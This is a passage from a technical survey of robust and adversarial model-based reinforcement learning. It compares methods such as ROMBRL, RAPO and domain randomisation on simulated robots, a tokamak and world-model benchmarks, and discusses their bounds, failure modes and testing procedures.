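Suppose the limit on average divergence is 0.001, and states where the pole leans steeply make up 1 per cent of the cartpole data. The adversary can then alter the dynamics in those states by a divergence of 0.1 if it leaves all other states unchanged. If they make up only 0.01 per cent of the data, it can alter them by 10, and there is no limit for state-action pairs that never occur. The uncertainty set therefore gives the adversary the most freedom where data are scarcest. This is appropriate for estimation error, but a state's rarity in the data is a poor indicator of how much a worn motor changes its dynamics.

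The robust Bellman equation is not exact for such a set. A step-by-step recursion would let the adversary use the whole budget at every state-action pair, making the result far too pessimistic. ROMBRL avoids this by following the gradient of the return over simulated runs under a single model, but it loses the convergence guarantee of robust value iteration.

The set also measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the sets described earlier, from the fitted model to the altered one. In this direction, the divergence can stay finite when the altered model adds an outcome that the fitted model rules out. Adding the two-state cartpole's missing bump, with a probability of 0.001, gives a divergence of only about 0.001. However, ROMBRL's networks predict Gaussian distributions, which can shift or widen but cannot add a small separate chance of a fall.

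#### The bound and the radius

Chen and colleagues prove that, if the set contains the real kernel, the learned policy's loss compared with any other policy is at most

√C/(1−γ)² · √( 4ρ + c·( √(L/N) + L/N ) ).

C measures how well the data cover the other policy's behaviour in the real system, N is the number of transitions, L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models, and c is a constant. The theorem assumes an exact solution of the game.

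At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000. Even with perfect coverage and unlimited data, keeping the bound below one point on a 100-point scale requires a radius of at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. The experiments used a radius of 10, which gives a bound of about 63,000 points.

The paper's radius for Gaussian models, given earlier, comes from the error in estimated means and variances. If a state-action pair occurs n times, the divergence between the estimated and true Gaussian falls as 1/n in each coordinate. Pairs with more data have smaller errors but more weight in the average. These effects cancel, so each distinct pair adds about the same amount, which is why the formula depends on the number of distinct pairs. Its factor of the squared state dimension looks larger than necessary, since the dimension itself seems to be enough for the supporting lemma.

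This derivation gives every pair its own mean and variance, but a neural network shares its weights across all pairs. Chen and colleagues did not use the formula in their experiments and kept the radius at 10. For a cartpole model that predicts four state coordinates and a reward, this radius allows all five predictions to be off by two standard deviations at once.

#### Results on noisy robots and a fusion reactor

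The robot tests used twelve datasets from the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. During testing, the researchers added noise to every state change, with a standard deviation equal to 5 per cent of the change.

The other three tasks involved a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. The controller had to make the plasma's rotation, its density or a measure of its pressure follow a target. Networks trained on records from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, simulated the machine.

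| Method | Type | Robots: average score (higher is better) | Tokamak: average tracking error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | Robust, model-based | 77.7 | 47.1 |
| MOBILE | Model-based | 70.7 | 155.5 |
| RORL | Robust, model-free | 62.3 | – |
| CQL | Model-free | 60.7 | 68.3 |
| RAMBO | Robust, model-based | 55.8 | 167.6 |
| COMBO | Model-based | 55.5 | 73.6 |
| EDAC | Model-free | 53.7 | 90.4 |
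| TRACER | Robust, model-free | 44.1 | – |
| Robust fitted Q-iteration | Robust, model-free | 30.9 | – |
| BAMCTS | Model-based | – | 165.5 |

ROMBRL came first on seven of the twelve robot datasets and on two of the three tokamak tasks. On the third tokamak task, which tracked pressure, its error was 70.9, higher than EDAC's 63.4.

Chen and colleagues also compare scores with and without noise on nine of the robot datasets. ROMBRL scored 92.8 without noise and 93.4 with it, while MOBILE fell from 95.9 to 85.3 and RAMBO from 82.7 to 66.0. The other methods' noise-free scores come from a public repository, so these drops may partly reflect differences between training runs. On one Walker2d dataset, for example, RAMBO scored 13.7 with noise, whereas Rigter and colleagues had reported 86.9 without it. Small random noise is also a milder test than a stiff joint or a heavier body, which would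 push the robot off course in the same way at every step.

A sweep on one Hopper dataset tested radii from 1 to 50. At 5 per cent noise a small radius was enough, but at 20 per cent a radius of 1 gave lower scores, and raising it to 20 or 50 restored them.

### Searching for the worst case during deployment

Herremans and colleagues leave training unchanged and add robustness when the policy is already in use. They start with a policy, a value function and an ensemble of models from MBPO, a standard model-based method. At each time step, their planner then does the following:

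1. Propose action sequences close to what the trained policy would do.
2. Simulate each sequence in the learned model.
3. After each predicted step, move the next state in the direction that lowers its value fastest, but no further than the radius. One to three gradient steps were enough.
4. Stop the simulation where two models in the ensemble disagree by more than a threshold.
5. Add up the rewards and the value of the last state, and improve the action sequences accordingly.

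The user can change the radius without retraining. But the value function still describes the nominal system, so planning accounts for disturbances only during the simulation. On Hopper, 40 simulated steps cover about a third of a second. The calculation is one application of the robust Bellman operator only when the simulation has a single step. Herremans and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for longer simulations, although these made Hopper more robust in their tests.

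Step 4 was essential. Without its cut-off, the method scored below the original policy on Reacher, the two-joint arm. Both the altered states and the new actions take the model outside its training data, where the planner optimises against dynamics that don't match the real system.

On Hopper with a heavier or lighter torso, raising the radius improved robustness at first. Radii of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 performed similarly, and performance fell at 0.12. The paper's formula limits the shift to the square of the radius. Herremans and colleagues tuned the radius and the disagreement threshold together by hand, because a larger radius takes the model further from its data. Simulations longer than 70 steps failed because the model's errors accumulated.

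The adversary accounted for only part of the improvement. On Reacher, ordinary planning with the same model and cut-off made the policy considerably more robust, but on Hopper the adversarial shifts were often the only part that helped.

The planner is also slow. A decision on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics card, but the robot needs one every 0.008 seconds. Those timings are for 20 simulated steps, and the chosen settings use 40.

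### Generating bad trajectories whole

A model that predicts one step at a time feeds its errors into the next prediction. Diffusion models can avoid this by gradually removing random noise to produce a whole trajectory of states, actions and rewards at once. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, steer this process towards trajectories with low returns and train the policy on them. Their algorithm, AD-RRL, also keeps collecting data from the training environment to update the diffusion model.

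The objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share α of trajectories. Equivalently, it is the lowest average return an adversary can produce by reweighting trajectories, if it can multiply the probability of each by at most 1/α. For example, if an upright pole falls with probability 0.001 per step, about 9.5 per cent of 100-step trajectories contain a fall. At α = 0.1, the adversary can raise this to about 95 per cent.

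This budget applies to the whole trajectory, so the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few critical moments. It reweights the starting state and the policy's own random choices as well as the transitions, and the resulting uncertainty set is not a rectangular set around a transition kernel. Like a KL adversary, it cannot produce a fall that has zero probability under the trajectory model.

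The exact worst share of trajectories is unknown during generation, so AD-RRL weights each trajectory in proportion to e^(−c·return). A KL adversary acting on whole trajectories would use the same weights, which can exceed the CVaR limit of 1/α. With c = 0.1, if one trajectory in a thousand earns 50 points less than the rest, its probability rises by a factor of about 129, while the limit at α = 0.1 is 10. The user has to tune the strength of the guidance to stay within the CVaR set. Foffano and colleagues report that AD-RRL outperformed existing robust methods on simulated robots with altered physics.

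### Learning the dual variable instead of the adversary

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, argue that adversaries that search through sampled models can miss the worst distribution, because it may lie between the samples. Their method, RAPO, returns to the KL dual form and trains a network to predict the dual variable for each state and action.

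Any model an adversary finds inside the set gives a value at or above the true worst case, while any choice of dual variable gives a value at or below it if the averages are exact. A small error in the dual variable has little effect on this value because the dual form is flat near its peak.

This protection depends on the samples, because RAPO estimates the averages from a limited number of next states, which brings back the optimistic bias described earlier. The network's training loss, as printed, also favours low values, although the dual form needs the maximum, and a very large dual variable β would lower the value without limit. The algorithm therefore relies on a separate bisection step that fits β to the radius.

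RAPO draws next states from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters, not from a learned world model. It gives more weight to simulators where the policy does badly. If three equally weighted simulators have average values of 90, 80 and 50, a moderate setting changes their weights to 10, 16 and 74 per cent, a KL divergence of 0.35 from equal weights. The same weights apply in every state, unlike in the mixture sets of Li and colleagues.

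Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. In the test, both were twice the training maximum. RAPO had a tracking error of 9.4 centimetres and no crashes, while domain randomisation had an error of 14.6 centimetres and crashed in 12 per cent of runs. The errors exclude runs that crashed. The paper bases the crash rates on 20 runs, but 12 per cent of 20 is 2.4, which is not a whole number. Zero crashes in 20 runs would be consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent.

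### How adversarial training fails, and how to tell

**The adversary exploits errors in the model.** When this happens, predicted returns become very low even though the policy still does well in the nominal system, and the ensemble's predictions disagree more along the adversary's trajectories. Shortening the simulations helps, as on Reacher, and Seo and Bajcsy exclude implausible latent states for the same reason. However, networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, so low disagreement does not prove that a trajectory is realistic.

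**Training becomes unstable.** Returns oscillate, or runs that differ only in their random seed end with very different returns. On the tokamak rotation task, RAMBO's average error was 300, with a standard deviation of 260 between runs. ROMBRL also had trouble on a Hopper dataset where it normally scores about 105, scoring 3.3 when the policy learned as fast as the model. Lowering the policy's learning rate by a factor of 100 restored high scores.

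**The adversary finds only a local worst case.** Suppose the cart is near the right-hand end of its track. A small shift to the left lowers its value slightly, while a shift to the right has no effect until the cart hits the end and the run is over. A gradient search therefore moves left and misses the much lower value at the end of the track. Starting the search from several points can reveal it.

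An adversary can also settle on one attack too early. In a test by Curi and colleagues, a greedy adversary for Inverted Pendulum quickly chose a small mass and never changed it, so the policy learned to handle that mass and performed poorly with others. The training curves of the policy and adversary may not show this problem, because the policy performs well against its own adversary. The most direct check is to freeze the policy and train a new adversary against it, from a different starting point and with enough time to learn. If the return drops well below the robust value from training, the original adversary was too weak. The absence of a drop doesn't rule out a worse case that neither adversary found.

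## Testing whether the policy is robust

Training a new adversary against a frozen policy can expose weaknesses the first adversary missed, but only under dynamics the adversary is allowed to choose. The real system may differ in other ways, so the policy also needs tests that don't depend on the training method.

### A test procedure

1. Train a baseline with the same learner, data and training budget but without the robust component. Measure both policies on the nominal system. The difference is what robustness costs if nothing changes.
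2. Before training, list the changes to test and their sizes. Use some of them to tune the radius and keep the rest for the final scores.
3. Increase each change step by step, from zero to beyond anything expected in deployment.
4. Include changes that lie outside the uncertainty set.
5. Apply several changes at once.
6. Search for harmful changes as well as sampling them at random.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report how much the results vary.

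The Pendulum, Cartpole and Reacher tests described earlier skipped the separation in step 2, so their scores may be too favourable.

Delays are a useful case for step 4. If a push takes effect one step late, the next state depends on the previous action, which is not part of the cartpole state, so no single transition kernel describes the delay. An uncertainty set covers the delay only if the set is large enough for the adversary to replace the effect of one push with that of another.

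For step 6, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses a newly trained adversary, as Curi and colleagues did. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a search that requires less computation, replacing each next state with the nearby state that has the lowest estimated value. At the largest search distance, the paper's method lost 37.9 per cent of its score, while two rivals lost 73.6 and 84.0 per cent. The quality of this search depends on the accuracy of the value estimates. Percentage losses can also mislead without the original scores, since a policy that falls from 90 to 72 loses a larger share than one that falls from 40 to 36 but still scores twice as high.

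Researchers often neglect step 7. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, graded one claim from each of 185 selected papers. In 145 cases the comparison isolated the ingredient the claim was about, but only 15 of these also reported the number of runs and the spread. More test episodes cannot replace more training runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across seeds, the difference between the mean scores of two methods with five seeds each has a standard error of about 9.5 points, however many test episodes each policy runs.

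The test simulators may be poor substitutes for the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues describe two ways to check. The first is to score several policies both in simulation and on the machine, then compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. This requires a fair number of policies, because with only five, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. The second is to replay actions recorded on the real machine in the simulator and measure how far the simulated states are from the recorded ones. This requires no new trials, but in an unstable system like cartpole the simulated and recorded states diverge quickly even if the simulator is good.

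### Why a curve over one parameter is not enough

Many papers show robustness by plotting a policy's score against one physical parameter, such as pole length. Each point is the average return under one kernel, while the robust value is the lowest average return over the whole uncertainty set. If the kernels on the curve belong to the set, the lowest point is an upper bound on the robust value. In the earlier friction example, a policy scored 90 at both low and high friction, but its robust value over the rectangular set was 80. If the kernels lie outside the set, the lowest point may not be an upper bound.

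The curve does not guarantee a score on the real system either, because every other parameter stays at its nominal value. Suppose the cart's motor nominally has twice the force that the controller needs. The controller can then cope with a motor at half strength, or with a cart and pole twice as heavy. If the motor is at two-thirds strength and the cart and pole are 1.5 times as heavy, each change is safe on its own curve. Together, however, they require a motor whose nominal force is 2.25 times what the controller normally needs, and this motor has only twice, so the pole falls.

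Testing every combination of parameter values soon becomes impractical. Seven parameters with five values each give 78,125 combinations, so a directed search has a better chance of finding the ones where the policy performs badly.

The lowest measured score also tends to be below the policy's true worst score, partly because of bad luck in the measurement. If a policy's true score is 80 in each of 20 conditions and each measurement has a standard error of 5, the lowest of the 20 measured scores will be about 71 on average. Running new episodes in the condition with the lowest score corrects this.

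### RobustRLlib: 17 robust methods, 273 settings

In the broadest comparison so far, *RobustRLlib* (October 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues implemented 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones and tested them under 273 perturbation settings. By their count, no earlier benchmark had evaluated more than four robust methods. RRLS (2024) tested four on continuous control, and the RWRL suite (2020) covered delays and combined changes but no robust methods.

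The main test compared 14 robust methods with the 6 standard ones in 220 settings covering walking robots, manipulation, mazes and vehicles. The researchers trained each method with five seeds and ran 20 episodes per setting. They scaled the scores so that 0 typically represents the score of a random policy and 100 that of a good reference policy. For the walking robots, they changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10 per cent at the mildest of four levels and by 40 per cent at the most severe.

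The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1, their smallest lead, at the most severe level, where robustness was most needed. Both groups' scores fell between those two levels.

Even this lead is partly due to the mix of methods. Six of the 14 robust methods learn from live interaction, compared with two of the six standard ones. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore also compare robust methods with the standard algorithms they are built on.

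| Family | Gain over own base algorithm (95% interval) | Methods in that comparison | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 | 9.5 |
| Online, changed training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, generative model of the dynamics | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 | 9.8 |

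The choice of baseline matters in the last row. Methods that learn a generative model of the dynamics beat the average standard method by 9.8 points, but most of their apparent robustness came from IQL, the standard offline algorithm they build on, which they beat by only 2.5 points.

The online comparison is not perfectly matched either. Two of the three methods in the first row trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm trained for 2 million. One of the two, ATLA-SA, also has a memory of its last 100 observations, which its base algorithm lacks.

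#### Robust fitted Q-iteration and the learned-model methods

The paper shows the individual scores of robust fitted Q-iteration, RAMBO and ROMBRL only in charts, but we can use the family averages to estimate roughly how they compare. IQL scored about 7.3 points above the average standard method. By this estimate, RAMBO scored about 8 points above that average, less than a point better than IQL. ROMBRL belongs to the generative family, whose three methods beat IQL by 2.5 points on average.

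Robust fitted Q-iteration and the model-free method RORL together average about 1 point below the standard methods. Chen, Hu and colleagues call RORL their strongest robust offline method, so robust fitted Q-iteration was probably well below the standard average, even though its best version from training could be used and the other methods were limited to their last.

The large radius may be the cause. The benchmark used a radius of 0.3 or 0.5 in total variation, and the simulated walking robots are deterministic. As on Cartpole, if the worst state has value zero, the radius has the same effect as lowering the discount factor, in this case to about 0.69 or 0.50, which leaves a planning horizon of two or three steps.

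The results are also weak evidence against the full forms of the other two methods, ROMBRL and RAMBO. The benchmark's version of ROMBRL sets the leader–follower correction, the method's main innovation, to zero, and RAMBO runs on Walker2d with its adversary switched off.

#### Separate and combined changes

A second test compared methods under different kinds of change, using 44 settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot. A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it did best. Among the online methods, ATLA-SA, which was designed for corrupted observations, did best on those and on altered actions, while DR-SAC, which uses domain randomisation to handle altered dynamics, did best on those and on delayed actions. The best offline method varied with the kind of change. These rankings come from a single robot and may not hold for others.

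The researchers then combined several changes. For Hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the robot, added noise to its motors and delayed its actions by one or two steps. For Pusher, an arm that pushes an object to a target, they changed the dynamics, sensor noise, control rate and target position.

ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest online and offline methods, both fell below half their nominal scores. Altered dynamics lowered scores more than any other single source of disturbance. Delays alone reduced the score on Hopper by about two-thirds, because a late action makes the robot fall, and moving the target reduced the score on Pusher by a quarter.

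Some of the Pusher ranges were extreme, with joint damping ranging from one-fiftieth to 1,800 times its normal value. The test shows that good results on separate changes do not carry over to combinations of them. It does not directly measure distributionally robust planning, because neither method plans against an uncertainty set of transition kernels.

#### A good score with a broken limit

Another test asked a Franka robot arm to open a drawer under 14 conditions beyond the training ranges, such as higher friction or longer delays. The test scored how much the arm strained its joints against their limits, with a maximum allowed score of 20 per episode. SPiDR-PPO and DR-PPO both use domain randomisation, which means training on randomised simulators, but only SPiDR-PPO takes this score into account. Both methods had a 99.6 per cent success rate, but SPiDR-PPO stayed within the maximum in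 84 per cent of episodes and DR-PPO never did.

DR-PPO's objective did not include the limit, so training did not penalize the policy for exceeding it. A robust value accounts only for what the reward measures, so tests must record every other limit that matters on the real machine.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation, which trains for the best average return over randomly varied simulators, is the main alternative to worst-case training. It needs no adversary and works with standard algorithms. Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with a role in some of robotics' best-known results on hardware, including dexterous manipulation, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing. Worst-case planning with learned models has a much shorter record on hardware, which includes LUCID's trials with a robot arm.

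DR-SAC's result in *RobustRLlib* deserves credit, with two qualifications. First, DR-SAC trained on changes of up to 10 per cent in gravity, body shape and motor strength. Its training therefore covered the parameters that varied in the main test, though it gave no information about how much they would vary. But two of the five dynamics settings on Hopper, a sudden push and random noise, were not part of training. Second, the online methods it was compared with used adversarial forces, corrupted observations or rewritten data. None planned against an uncertainty set around a learned model, so the benchmark does not compare the two approaches directly.

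#### Why training for the average can work

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) models the method as a latent Markov decision process. Chance picks one simulator at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end, and the policy has to act without knowing which one it is. The paper reduces the question of how well the policy transfers to the question of how quickly a learner can adapt to an unknown system. In outline:

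1. Suppose there are M simulators, all equally likely, and one of them matches the real system exactly.
2. Imagine a learner that experiments at the start of each episode to find out which simulator it is in, then acts accordingly. Compared with the best policy for each simulator, it loses L points on average.
3. Domain randomisation finds the policy with the best average return, so that policy also loses at most L on average.
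4. A policy cannot do better than the best policy for a simulator, so none of the M losses is negative. The loss in the real system is therefore at most M·L.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens the resulting bounds. For episodes of H steps, the loss is of order M³·log(MH) if the simulators are clearly distinguishable, and √(M³·H·log(MH)) if they are not.

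With ten simulators and 1,000 steps, the first expression is about 9,200, but an episode can earn at most 1,000 points. At 100,000 steps it is about 13,800, or 14 per cent of the maximum. The bound is useful only for long episodes, where the points lost while identifying the simulator are a small share of the total.

The argument requires a policy with memory, because the policy has to learn from what happens during the episode. In the earlier example with an unknown wind direction, a controller with memory got about twice the reward of one without. Many practical versions use a policy that sees only the current state, and such a policy may fall well short of the bound.

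#### Fitting the randomisation to data

Someone still has to choose the parameter ranges. Fickinger and colleagues study a version that fits them to recorded transitions from the real system. It chooses the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over the parameters ξ to maximise

Σ log E_ξ[ P_ξ(s′|s,a) ],

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions and the average inside the logarithm runs over the parameters.

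They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters, with zero variance, as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the real system belongs to the family of simulators, that the parameters lie in a bounded region, and that the transition probabilities change continuously with the parameters. It also assumes that every candidate distribution gives each recorded transition a probability density above some fixed minimum, and that no other distribution over parameters reproduces the real dynamics (identifiability). An additional smoothness condition strengthens the result from convergence in probability to convergence with probability one.

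With unlimited data, the variance falls to zero and domain randomisation becomes ordinary system identification. The policy then has no protection if the hinge later becomes stiff, so a designer who expects wear has to keep some of the variation deliberately. The theorem does not apply if the real cart has an effect that no simulator includes.

#### When to prefer which

Domain randomisation needs an adjustable simulator, a list of the parameters that may vary and a probability distribution over them. Robust planning with a ball around a learned model instead needs a distance measure and a radius. Its guarantee also covers dynamics that change during an episode, provided they stay inside the ball, whereas the theory of domain randomisation assumes that one simulator stays correct throughout.

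The choice of policy can depend on the probabilities. In the example from the start of this report, one controller scores 100 with a smooth hinge and 60 with a stiff one, and the other scores 95 and 85. Domain randomisation picks the first if fewer than one in six simulators has a stiff hinge. A worst-case method picks the second however rare the stiff hinge is, as long as the set includes it.

Domain randomisation is the better starting point if an engineer can name the likely variations and an occasional poor run is acceptable. Worst-case training is preferable if a single failure would be very damaging, or if nobody can say how likely the deviations are. He and Xu similarly argue that worst-case training helps when the target is unknown and failure is damaging, but otherwise needlessly lowers performance.

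Randomisation and robust training can also be combined by optimising the policy for the randomised simulators where it does worst, instead of for the average across all of them. Neither approach makes up for a badly wrong simulator. He and Xu cite a four-legged robot for which randomisation was not enough, and the policy transferred only after researchers improved the motor model. If a policy fails abruptly on the real machine, they recommend comparing real and simulated trajectories to find missing dynamics. If it is only too cautious, they suggest checking whether the randomisation is too broad.

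### World models fail under small visual changes

Learned world models have an additional weakness because they must first turn a camera image into a latent state. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *stable-worldmodel* using Push-T, a task in which a small pusher moves a T-shaped block into position. Planning with the best two world models succeeded in 94 and 92 per cent of cases on tasks similar to the training data. In a separate test, they changed one property of the scene at a time, but success rates there were lower even with nothing changed.

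| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Changing the background colour cut the success rate of two models from about half to 6 per cent, although it does not affect how the block moves. Robust planning over transitions offers little protection against this, because the uncertainty set surrounds the prediction from the current latent state. If the network encodes the image wrongly, the whole set is in the wrong place.

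Prediction error was also a poor predictor of whether a plan would fail. Maes and colleagues found that the distributions of prediction error for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under strong changes. A radius calibrated on prediction error may therefore reflect the errors accurately and still be a poor guide to whether the plan will work.

The size of a visual change is a poor guide to how much it will reduce a policy's performance. In a test of a camera-guided robot with two arms, Chen, Hu and colleagues found that heavy blur altered the images by only 13 per cent but reduced performance to a third of its nominal level. A brightness change that altered the images about seven times as much had almost no effect on performance. The same policy kept 95 per cent of its performance under the largest change in gravity tested.

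### Optimising real performance directly

Accuracy may be the wrong target for a simulator when the goal is success on the real system. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* that a simulator only has to rank the best action first in every state. In the earlier example where the controller could park the cart for 20 points, balancing was the better choice at any fall rate below about four per cent per step. If the real rate is one per cent, a simulator with a rate of three per cent still produces the best policy.

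They propose tuning the simulator by the real return of the policy it produces:

1. Train a policy in the simulator until its policy gradient g is zero.
2. Run the policy on the real system and estimate how changes to the policy would affect its real return.
3. Calculate how the trained policy would change if the simulator's parameters changed slightly.
4. Adjust those parameters in the direction that raises the real return, and repeat.

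Step 3 uses the fact that g must remain zero. For policy parameters φ and simulator parameters θ, the sensitivity is

dφ/dθ = −(∂g/∂φ)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂θ.

This is close to the second-order correction in ROMBRL, but this method tunes the simulator for the opposite purpose, to make the policy succeed.

Aljalbout and colleagues report related evidence from two studies. In one, a model that was most accurate near high-return behaviour led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. In the other, tuning a simulator's parameters for control performance worked better than planning with the most likely parameter values.

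Anand and colleagues tested the full bi-level method only on simple simulated examples, so the evidence for it is still limited. The method also needs repeated runs on the real system while the policy may still be poor, which simulator training is usually meant to avoid. Where such runs are practical, they measure the policy's real performance without requiring a distance or a radius. But they cover only the machine's condition during training, so a policy tuned this way has no built-in protection against later changes, such as a hinge that stiffens after a year.
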